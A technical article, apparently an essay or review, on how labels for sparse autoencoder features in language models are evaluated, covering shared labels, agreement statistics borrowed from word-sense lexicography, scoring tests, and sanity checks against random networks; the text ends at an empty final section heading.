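Labels may be too broad even when the features are at a useful level of detail. Feature splitting produces groups of similar features, and one short label can easily fit a whole group. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often features share a label. It uses labels that people wrote for features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M during the sparse feature circuits project, which traced how features combine to produce a model's output.

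The 722 labelled features had only 235 distinct labels. Of these features, 593 (82.1%) shared their label with at least one other, using 106 labels in total, and the other 129 each had a unique label. One label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. McCann calls this sharing of labels *descriptive collision*. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings.

McCann measures the resulting uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of N features takes log₂ N bits, and a label that belongs to n features leaves log₂ n bits still to find. The average shortfall is

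$$\text{missing bits} = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where the sum runs over the distinct labels and $n_a$ is the number of features with label a.

A set of eight features might have four labelled "plural nouns", two labelled "singular nouns", and two with unique labels. Picking out one feature takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once its label is known, picking it out still takes (4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits on average, so the labels supply 1.75 bits.

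For the 722 features, the calculation gives:

| Quantity | Bits |
|:---|---:|
| Needed to pick out one feature (log₂ 722) | 9.50 |
| Supplied by the label | 6.65 |
| Missing | 2.85 |

Since 2^2.85 is about 7, a reader who knows only the label is typically as uncertain as if choosing among seven equally likely features. This average gives little weight to very large groups. By a plain average, a randomly chosen feature's label belongs to more than 20 features, as the sizes of the 15 largest groups show. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the 2.85 missing bits (about 0.93).

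### How far the figures apply

These features are not a random sample. Many labels from the circuits project mention plurals, which is unsurprising because the project studied grammatical number, among other things. A random selection from the same feature sets would probably have more varied labels. The 82.1% figure describes this collection and is not an estimate for features in general.

Of the 106 reused labels, 60 appear on features in at least two layers. McCann counts these as clear cases of collision, because features in different layers are different objects. But anyone who looks up a feature normally knows which layer it is in, so the label doesn't have to supply it. McCann writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but the accompanying table counts combinations of layer and component (here called sites). Dividing each label's number of features by its number of sites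 changes which labels look worst.

| Label | Features | Sites | Average per site |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 | 5.6 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 | 2.4 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| singular animate nouns | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The ten features labelled "she" are better evidence of a labelling problem than the 101 labelled "plural nouns", because knowing the site doesn't help distinguish the "she" features from one another.

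The count has two smaller weaknesses. McCann reports 470 features from one model and 277 from the other, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722. The analysis also treats labels as the same only if their wording is identical, so it counts "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three labels, although a reader might not see any difference. Counting near-synonyms together would make the problem look worse.

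McCann also did not analyse any automated labels, but expects them to collide at least as often, because language models see fewer activations than the human experts did and tend to write generic descriptions. That is plausible, but the human labels averaged only three words, while the labeller that Paulo and colleagues used writes labels about a sentence long. Exact repeats should be rarer in longer labels, even if many mean nearly the same thing.

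### Why a high score can hide a shared label

Detection scoring tests whether a label predicts where a feature fires, one feature at a time. Suppose one feature fires on sour milk and another on mouldy bread, and both are labelled "spoiled food". When the first feature is tested, the label fits every passage where the feature fires. It fits almost none of the passages where the feature does not fire, because those come from random text, which rarely mentions spoiled food. The label therefore scores nearly 100% for the first feature, and likewise for the second.

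McCann offers a proof that detection scores cannot reveal collision. Two features with the same label that fire on exactly the same test texts must receive the same score. This is correct, but no description of those texts could tell such features apart. The milk and bread features are a more useful case because they fire on different texts. Detection scoring could reveal the problem if the test included enough passages about other spoiled food.

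McCann's proposed alternative, *discrimination scoring*, makes that comparison directly:

1. Find the features most similar to the one under test.
2. For each of these neighbours, choose pairs of texts. The feature under test fires on one text but the neighbour does not, and on the other text it is the other way round.
3. Give a language model the label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
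4. Count how often it gives the higher probability to the right text.

The label "spoiled food" should do no better than chance at separating sour milk from mouldy bread, while "milk and cream that have gone sour" should almost always separate them. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes 64 judgements per feature. McCann has not yet tried the test on real labels.

The test could miss related features because of how it chooses neighbours. McCann proposes to measure the similarity of two features by dividing the number of cases where both fire by the number where at least one does. But feature splitting tends to produce features that hardly ever fire together. The milk and bread features might have a similarity near zero, so the test would never compare them. Similarity of direction should work better for such pairs, since Templeton and colleagues found that features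 with similar directions usually have related meanings. McCann mentions this option but has not compared the two measures.

A correction that takes less compute divides each detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would divide the score of each of the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" by 101, whether or not they do different things. A labeller could also raise its scores by rewording labels without adding any information.

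### Labels that tell neighbours apart

A traditional dictionary definition names the kind of thing a word refers to, the *genus*, and then the *differentiae*, which distinguish it from others of that kind. For example, a tiger is a large cat with stripes. Without the stripes, the definition would also fit a lion. Similarly, defining a *crony* as a friend leaves out what distinguishes cronies from other friends.

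The label "plural nouns" names a class (the genus) but not what distinguishes one feature in that class from another (the differentiae). The labellers sometimes recorded these differences in a separate notes field. According to these notes, one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra, another in scientific writing and code, and another mainly on the objects of prepositions. Moving the notes into the labels would give "plural nouns in algebra" and "plural nouns, mainly as objects of prepositions". Only 70 of the 722 features had notes, so for most features someone would have to go back to the passages to find the differences.

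The lexicographer Penelope Stock objected to using this form of definition to decide how many senses a word has. According to Kilgarriff, she argued that it was circular, because lexicographers look for a different genus only after deciding that there are two senses. She also thought it unsuitable for many words, such as *culture*, whose senses have no clear boundaries between them. The first objection matters less for features, because the SAE has already separated them and the labeller only has to describe the difference. The second still applies, because neighbouring features may differ in ways that no short phrase can describe.

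To find the differentiae, the labeller needs to read passages from both features, especially those where only one fires. The standard procedure shows passages from one feature at a time, so the labeller can't know that "plural nouns" would fit a hundred other features. This comparison takes extra work and may need repeating if researchers train a larger set of features with more neighbours. It makes sense to start with features that share a label within the same layer and component, such as the ten called "she".

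Sometimes the labeller will find no difference between the features. They may be duplicates produced by accident in training, or they may differ only in their effect on the output. With a label such as "she; no difference found from the other nine in this layer", the reader would at least know that someone had compared them.

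## Agreement between labellers, and what it does not show

A second labeller who compared the ten features called "she" might find differences that the first one missed. If two people read the same passages and describe them differently, a label may reflect the person who wrote it as much as the feature. Researchers who study word senses have measured such disagreement for decades, and their methods also apply to features. But labellers can also agree for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

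### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items to which two annotators give the same answer:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items with the same answer}}{\text{all items}}$$

Some of this agreement is luck. *Kappa* corrects for it by estimating how often the two would agree if each gave their usual mix of answers at random. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the two annotators give answer $k$, then

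$$P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 passages fits a label, and they agree on 90. The table shows two ways this could happen. In both, each person says "fits" for five of the ten passages they disagree on, so the two say "fits" equally often overall.

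| | Half the answers are "fits" | 85% of the answers are "fits" |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Both say "fits" | 45 | 80 |
| Both say "doesn't fit" | 45 | 10 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.61 |

For the right-hand column, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

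The lower figure reflects a real weakness. In the right-hand column, each person rejects 15 passages and the other person rejects only 10 of those, compared with 45 out of 50 in the left-hand column. Labellers revise a label when they find passages that don't fit it, so agreement on those passages matters a good deal.

*Krippendorff's alpha* does a similar job for any number of annotators, even if some of them skip items. It starts from disagreement:

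$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two answers to the same item. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn at random from the whole study. With yes-or-no answers, a pair counts as 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The right-hand column has 200 answers, of which 170 are "fits" and 30 are "doesn't fit", so

$$D_o = 0.10, \qquad D_e = \frac{2 \times 170 \times 30}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.256, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.61$$

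Alpha is almost the same as kappa, but it has the advantage that researchers can choose how to count disagreement. For ratings from 1 to 5, they can use the squared difference, so that a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

Both measures need a fixed set of answers, or a rule for measuring how much two answers differ. If one labeller writes "spoiled food" and another writes "things past their best", someone has to decide whether those are the same label before computing kappa.

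### Lexicographers tagging the same citations

Annotators labelling word senses usually choose one sense for each citation from a dictionary's list. Computer scientists wanted to use these choices as correct answers for testing programs that identify senses, but people did not agree well enough. Kilgarriff's *SENSEVAL* describes a team in Singapore that had linguistics undergraduates tag text another project had already tagged. Both projects used WordNet's full list of fine-grained senses, and their choices matched only 57% of the time. In an earlier psychological experiment, agreement averaged 68%. If people agree on 57% of citations, it is hard to say what a program's score of 75% means.

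In 1998, Kilgarriff tried to do better in an exercise he coordinated, now known as Senseval-1. *95% Replicability for Manual Word Sense Tagging* (Kilgarriff, 1999) lists the precautions. Professional lexicographers did the tagging, using a dictionary with long entries and many examples. They could give a citation several senses or mark it "unassignable". Two or three of them tagged each citation, and if their answers differed at all, another lexicographer decided. The data covered 35 words, with around 200 citations for most of them.

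The organisers repeated the whole procedure for four words, using lexicographers who had not seen the citations before, to test whether the result depended on who did the work.

| Word | Senses | Citations | Agreement between the two rounds |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| *generous* | 6 | 227 | 88.7% |
| *onion* | 5 | 214 | 98.9% |
| *sack* | 12 | 260 | 99.4% |
| *shake* | 36 | 356 | 95.1% |
| All four | | 1,057 | 95.5% |

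Kilgarriff concluded that the earlier worries could be set aside. However, the 95.5% measures agreement between two complete rounds of labelling, not between two people. Each round included arbitration, which had already resolved many individual disagreements. The figure also includes partial credit for cases where the rounds chose overlapping sets of senses. There were 7 complete mismatches and 240 partial ones. If each of these is one citation, the two rounds gave exactly the same answer for 810 of the 1,057, or about 77%.

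Nor does the rise from 57% to 95.5% show which precaution helped. The taggers, the dictionary, the rules and the scoring all changed together.

*Shake* has six times as many senses as *generous*, yet lexicographers agreed on it more often. For the citation "Give plants generous root space", they chose the sense "abundant; copious" in one round and "(of a room or building) large in size; spacious" in the other. The second definition only partly fits, because the soil around a plant can be spacious but isn't a room. Kilgarriff found that the mismatches generally came from vague, overlapping definitions, or from definitions that only partly matched the citation.

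How evenly a word's uses are spread over its senses also matters. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig (2000), in *English SENSEVAL*, measure this by entropy, which is low when one sense dominates and high when all are equally common. *Slight* and *generous* both have six senses, but their entropies are 1.28 and 2.30 bits, and the maximum for six senses is 2.58. The sense-identifying programs in the exercise did worse on words with high entropy, and entropy predicted their scores better than the number of senses did. When one sense dominates, annotators also often agree by chance, which kappa is meant to correct for. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig report agreement without such a correction, so chance agreement may account for part of the gap between *generous* and *sack*.

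People who tag word senses can check their tags only against other speakers' judgements, so human agreement limits how well anyone can measure a sense-tagging program. With features, activation records show whether a feature fires on *stale*, whatever the labellers think. Agreement between labellers matters for questions that the activations leave open, such as whether *stale* in a passage about cached data belongs in the same category as *mouldy* in one about bread.

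### Merging senses until annotators agree

Better annotators can raise agreement, and so can changing the senses. In the project whose tags the Singapore team tried to match, the taggers at first had to accept WordNet's senses as they were. According to Kilgarriff, when taggers couldn't make sense of a distinction, they chose between the two senses arbitrarily. The project solved this by letting them send corrections to the dictionary's editors.

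OntoNotes, a large annotation project that began in the 2000s, kept a distinction between word senses only if annotators agreed when applying it. Its linguists grouped WordNet's fine senses into broader ones, and annotators tested the groups on a small sample of sentences. If they agreed less than 90% of the time, the linguists revised the groups and the annotators tested them again.

The trouble is that merging senses can hardly fail to raise raw agreement. Suppose two annotators sort 100 citations of *generous* into "money", "abundant" and "spacious". They agree on all 40 about money. Each of them divides the other 60 equally between "abundant" and "spacious", but they agree on only 36 of these. Raw agreement is then 76%, and kappa is

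$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2)}{1 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2)} = \frac{0.42}{0.66} \approx 0.64$$

If the editor merges "abundant" and "spacious", raw agreement and kappa both become perfect. Merging all three senses also gives 100% raw agreement, but kappa is then undefined, because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

In this case merging may well be right, because the annotators' kappa on the 60 difficult citations was only 0.2. But low agreement can also mean that a distinction is real but hard to see. For example, one feature might fire when a model is about to mislead a user, and another on stories about liars. Labellers who see only short passages may often confuse the two. Labelling both "deception" would produce excellent agreement, but readers couldn't use the label to tell whether the model is lying. The choice to lump or split should depend on what readers need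 to know rather than on what annotators find easy.

Some linguists have avoided forced choices by asking annotators to rate how well each sense fits each use, for example from 1 to 5. One person might give the root space 5 for "abundant" and 4 for "spacious", and another might give it 4 and 5. If they had to choose one sense, they would disagree completely, but their ratings show they see the phrase in nearly the same way. Senseval's multiple tags recorded some of this, but not the degrees. Rating takes more work, since every citation of *shake* would need 36 ratings. A feature with two or three proposed patterns would need far fewer, and the ratings would show which passages lie between them.

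### When several people describe one feature

The closest match to a group of lexicographers working separately comes from research on image models. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues recruited online workers to describe neurons from seven networks. Three workers described each neuron. Each saw the images that activated it most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and summed them up in one sentence. The workers were non-specialists who were paid 8 cents a description and spent about 30 seconds on each.

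The researchers measured agreement between the free-text descriptions by using a language model to compare how similar their wording was. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) later used the workers' sentences as correct answers for testing automatic labelling methods. The single word "depictions", given to every neuron, scored higher than the labels from any of the methods, although it has the same fault as a dictionary sense broad enough to cover every citation. The later researchers suspect that the three descriptions of a neuron often differed so much that a specific label could not match them well, while a generic word was a little like all of them. They decided that the collection was unreliable for comparing methods.

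In a smaller experiment, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), five people grouped and named what an image model responded to in pictures of 12 species of bird. They could recognise much of it, though individuals differed somewhat. The researchers had suggested in advance that a standard vocabulary might work for everyone if people's groups overlapped heavily, and that otherwise explanations might have to suit the person reading them.

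No one appears to have asked several people to write labels independently for the same large sample of SAE features in language models and then measured how often the labels meant the same thing. The published agreement figures come from easier tasks.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had two experts assign features to categories. They agreed on 84.2% of the features, with a kappa of 0.79, and a third expert settled the rest. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 25%, so no single category dominated enough to inflate the result. But both experts saw category suggestions from GPT-4o, and two people who follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. The guidelines also required them to choose the dominant category if several applied, so they could agree perfectly on one sense of a feature that had two.

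In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged finished interpretations of 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores. They rated how plausible each interpretation was, and their ratings differed by at most one point for 37 features. Weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, was 0.84. When they had to choose a category for each feature, they agreed on only 28 of the 40, and kappa was 0.58. Judging that an explanation is plausible is easier than classifying what it describes, and much easier than arriving at the same explanation from the passages alone.

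*C²R* (2026) compared people with a language model. Three people repeated the automated labelling and testing procedure on 30 features, and each made 450 predictions about whether a feature would fire. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. How impressive this is depends on how often the answer was "no". If the people and the model had each said "no" 95% of the time, they would have matched on 90.5% of predictions by chance, and kappa would be about 0.72. The people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.74, which is respectable but much less striking than 97.3%. The comparison doesn't show how well the three people agreed with one another.

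*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) comes closer to independent labelling, using two language models instead of people. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini each described the same features from the same ten strongest passages, and Gemini Flash scored all the descriptions. The researchers also scored three paraphrases of each description to see how much the score depended on wording. This design compares the labels' scores, not their meanings, so two labels can both score 0.8 while one describes food and the other decay. Two language models trained on much the same text may also share habits that two people would not.

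### Finding the odd passage out

All these comparisons mix two questions: whether the passages have something in common, and whether people can put it into words. According to Kilgarriff, lexicographers sort citations before they can explain how they did it. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests only the sorting. It counts a feature as interpretable if a person can tell passages where it fires from passages where it doesn't, without using a label.

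Their main test, *intruder detection*, works like this:

1. Choose four 32-token passages on which the feature fires at similar strength, and mark the tokens where it fires.
2. Add a passage on which other features fire but this one doesn't, and mark about as many tokens in it at random.
3. Ask a person or a language model which of the five is the intruder.
4. Repeat with passages from different strengths, and take the share of correct answers as the feature's score.

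The two researchers did the human part themselves, on 105 features from a small language model, and averaged 64%, where guessing would give 20%. Correcting for guessing with the kappa formula gives (0.64 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.55. On the strongest activations they reached 78%. About a third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%.

Largely the same features were easy or hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for people, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their scores. People did somewhat better than the model on most features. Paulo and Belrose take this as good news, because it suggests the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

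They also compared the two people's scores on 40 features and found a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough, because each person saw only three to five sets of passages per feature. With five sets, a feature's score can take only six values. A high correlation means only that the two people succeeded on the same features. One might have spotted the intruder because it wasn't about football and the other because it lacked the letters *buff*. They would get the same score but write different labels.

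The intruders also came from other features in general rather than close neighbours, so the test, like detection scoring, can't show whether two similar features differ.

A variation on the test helps show how well a feature's strongest examples represent its weaker ones. All five passages activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different tenth of the ranking by activation strength. If most features had a single meaning regardless of strength, picking the intruder would be guesswork. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time with four passages from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, but only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing, with four weak passages and a strong intruder. Passages that activate a feature strongly are more alike than those that activate it weakly, which are too varied for a strong intruder to stand out.

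Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes less compute. It uses a small model to measure whether passages that activate a feature resemble one another more than they resemble other passages. Its scores correlated with human intruder detection at 0.78, while scores from the usual detection test, which depends on a written label, correlated at only 0.48. A low detection score may therefore reflect a bad label rather than a feature with no pattern.

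### Simple patterns that mislead

Several careful people could find the same pattern in a feature's passages and still be describing something that the model doesn't use. A wider collection of text might also show that the pattern is only part of what the feature responds to.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found this problem in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons that seem to encode a single, simple concept but encode something far more complex. The same can be true of combinations of neurons, which correspond to other directions in the model's internal space.

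The researchers trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space. If similar sentences lie close together, the ones at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. They also attribute it to the texts, because an ordinary collection covers only a small part of the range of sentences English allows. Having more annotators read the same sentences would not correct this.

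BERT is an old model, and SAE features might be less misleading because training has selected their directions. Repeating the labelling on a network with random weights, or on an SAE that stays close to its random starting point, can test this. If those labels score just as well, a good score is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Two more recent studies have done this, using language models instead of human annotators.

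### Features of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the tables that link tokens to the model's internal vectors. As a control, they ran trained models but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

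Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and judged whether the right tokens were marked in new passages. For the largest model, the score curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the others. This fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated trained from random versions of a one-layer model.

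The control helps to explain the result. A randomised network still turns each token into the same numbers every time, so an SAE can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. In the control, every occurrence of a token gets new numbers, and these features disappear. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, so the features there kept responding to one or a few tokens.

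Some of the labels made these features sound more abstract than they were. In layer 20 of a randomised version of the largest model, where a reader might expect abstract ideas, Llama described a feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The three passages that activated it most strongly mentioned Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. "Words containing *Stark*" would have been a better label. Two people would probably agree on that label quickly, and it would score well, even though the network had never learned anything. Nobody seems to have measured human agreement on such features, but there is no obvious reason for it to be low.

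Heap and colleagues found SAE features in trained models that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well, which the randomised models did not produce. They argue that an average score hides this difference, and they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. They tested one family of models and one labeller.

A more demanding test can distinguish a trained model from a randomised one. Shi and colleagues describe such a test on models given chess games as lists of moves. The researchers tried to reconstruct the board position from the SAE features alone. The best SAEs on a trained model scored 0.85, while SAEs on a randomised model scored 0.01. A label for a chess feature might fit its passages equally well in both models, even though only the trained model represents where the pieces are.

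### SAEs that stay close to random

The other study keeps the trained language model and restricts the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with versions that had some part kept at or near its random starting values. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each, using up to 15 of the passages on which the feature fired most strongly, and then predicted from the label whether the feature would fire on each of 100 other passages. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 on average, and a version whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.88.

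This version is a restricted SAE rather than a random one, because "near" allows more learning than it may suggest. Each direction could turn until its cosine similarity with its starting position was 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept, but turning it 37 degrees towards that concept can raise the similarity to about 0.6. The encoder, which determines when each feature fires, was also free to learn.

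The version with random, fixed encoder weights is a harsher test because those weights determine in advance which patterns each feature responds to, apart from the threshold. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which is a clear loss, but those features still had fairly accurate labels.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Four designs each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most frequently active. The fourth recovered 43%. Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real model, so a failure like this would be invisible there.

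The researchers describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs. The labelling scores come from a single training run, and the researchers did not test related methods such as transcoders. Shi and colleagues add that the unfrozen parts were still trained. They also report that an SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse than a fully trained one on a task that involved controlling a model's behaviour through a few features.

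A study of agreement could include the same kinds of control with little extra work. The organisers would mix passages from real features with passages chosen by random directions and by features of a randomised network, hide their origin from the labellers, and report kappa separately for each group. If kappa were 0.8 for every group, the result would show that the labellers read alike, but it would reveal nothing about the trained model.

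## Tests of labels on new text and by intervention

Labellers can agree on a wrong label, so researchers also test labels against the feature itself. They use the label to predict something the labeller has not seen, such as whether the feature fires on a new sentence, and then run the model to check the prediction.

### One label under three scores

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their tests with a feature labelled "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A tight end is a player who blocks opponents and catches passes.

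The hardest test is *simulation scoring*, which OpenAI used for neurons. A language model, here called the scorer, estimates the activations from the label, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. The table gives invented values for one fragment of text.

| | Patriots | tight | end | Rob | Gronkowski | had | his | boss |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
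| Real activation ($a$) | 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorer's estimate ($e$) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(e-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2 \sum (e-\bar e)^2}} = \frac{80}{\sqrt{78 \times 96}} \approx 0.92$$

The scorer missed the weak activation on the player's name, but this hardly lowers the score.

In *detection scoring*, the scorer only has to pick the passage about the Patriots' tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. This is easier because the scorer does not have to say which word matters. Even if the feature actually fired on *Patriots*, a scorer using the label would still classify both passages correctly.

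*Fuzzing* would catch that mistake, because it tests whether the scorer can tell right marks from wrong ones. The scorer should accept marks on *tight end* and reject a mark on *about* in a sentence about offensive line coaches. It should also accept the marks in a third passage, which are on *running backs* and on the *end* of *defensive end*. A scorer could reasonably read the label's phrase "specifically the tight end position" as excluding other positions, and would then wrongly reject the marks in the third passage.

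Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no tests partly because they need less compute. They also argue that an SAE feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. Across about 600 features, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation scores, while detection scores had a correlation of only 0.44. A score of 0.8 could therefore mean a good label or a mediocre one, depending on the test.

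None of these tests is designed to find text that fits the label but does not activate the feature. A good score also does not show that the feature reflects something the model learned, since Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same scores from SAEs that stayed close to their random starting points.

### Writing text to fit the label

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such text. They tested 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen at random from those with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such labels, the top 0.6%.

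The researchers treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the label and nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. The label precision is the share of these sentences on which the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each one fit the label. The share that fit is the label recall. They checked the sentences by hand and removed ambiguous ones.

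Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on *Wednesday* but not on *Thursday*, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One labelled "color-related words" fired on *violet* and *pink* but not on *magenta*.

The researchers counted any activation above zero as firing. This raises the precision figure, because even a trace of activation counts as a success, but it probably lowers the recall figure, because OpenAI's labeller had seen only the passages with the strongest activations and the test may include weak ones.

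The combined measure of precision and recall had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation is weak evidence about the rest of the scale. But among OpenAI's best labels, the score did not help in choosing which to trust.

Huang and colleagues explain with an example how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five passages that activated the neuron strongly, which would all contain "2000", and five random ones. The mistake comes to light only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages do, the chance of this is

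$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the random passages does is about 0.5%. The label would therefore get a perfect score 99.5% of the time, even though the neuron fires on only one of the two years the label names. Even with 100 random passages, as in the detection tests that Paulo and colleagues ran, the chance is still under 10%. If someone instead writes sentences to fit the label, about half will mention 2001, which makes the mistake obvious.

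This kind of test depends on how the writer understands the label, and many labels are vague. Over 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks, the same problem as with the tight end. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in something more exact, such as a programming language. That would work well for a feature that fires on years, but badly for one that fires on spoiled food. An easier remedy is to explain the conventions at the front, as dictionaries do. A guide for labellers could reserve "only" for cases where the feature does not fire on the rest of the category, and "especially" for cases where it does.

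### Near misses

A lexicographer defining *generous* learned most from the sentence about a large fine, because it nearly fits the definition but English speakers would not use the word there. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similar near misses for features, replacing random passages with sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the neuron that fires on "2000", a passage about 2001 would be a good choice. They report that this exposes biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce overly broad labels and ignore polysemanticity.

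They also replace the single description in each label with a structure of separate components, and use a labeller that refines its descriptions step by step along the branches of a tree. They found that these changes, which make a label more like a dictionary entry with numbered senses, improved label quality.

Near misses of this kind test the edge of the pattern in the activating passages, but they are less likely to reveal a false item elsewhere in the label. If the label is "spoiled food and outdated data" but the feature fires only on food, the near misses will be about fresh milk and new bread, not about caches. Text written to fit the label would reveal that mistake, so the two methods work best together. McCann's discrimination scoring, which takes its difficult examples from neighbouring features, tests for another kind of error.

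### Good labels for unreliable features

When a feature fails to fire on text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or the SAE may have learned a feature with gaps, like the one for words beginning with S that did not fire on *short*. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, try to separate these causes by leaving the label out. They collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, mostly those where it fires most strongly, and have GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new texts on which it fires. In early trials they also showed GPT-4.1 mini an automated label, and the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to labels that were too general.

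The researchers applied the test to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, only 2,061 were suitable. The rest either fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens or too often stopped firing when the researchers cut the passages to about 20 tokens. Among the suitable features, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

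With only ten texts per feature, some features will score low by chance. If every feature fired on 85% of similar texts, about 13 of the 1,347 would score half or less, but practically none would score a fifth or less. Chance therefore explains some of the 82 features that scored half or less, but almost none of the 23 that scored a fifth or less.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so annotators rated a mixture of texts without knowing where each came from. They called 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its activating passages, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. At least one annotator was also an author, but this is less of a concern because the ratings were blind.

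Even so, a text can look right to people and still lack something the feature depends on. For example, a feature might fire on *watermelon* only in recipes written in the imperative. If neither GPT-4.1 mini nor the annotators noticed, this consistent but narrow feature would appear to have gaps. Either way, anyone relying on the label faces the same problem. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it fires on only some of them, studying it shows how the model handles those requests, not harmful requests in general.

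Average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including the Matryoshka design, which is meant to prevent such gaps. These averages cover only fairly common features that respond to short passages. The researchers excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, and nobody knows how sensitive the excluded features are.

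### Features labelled "reasoning"

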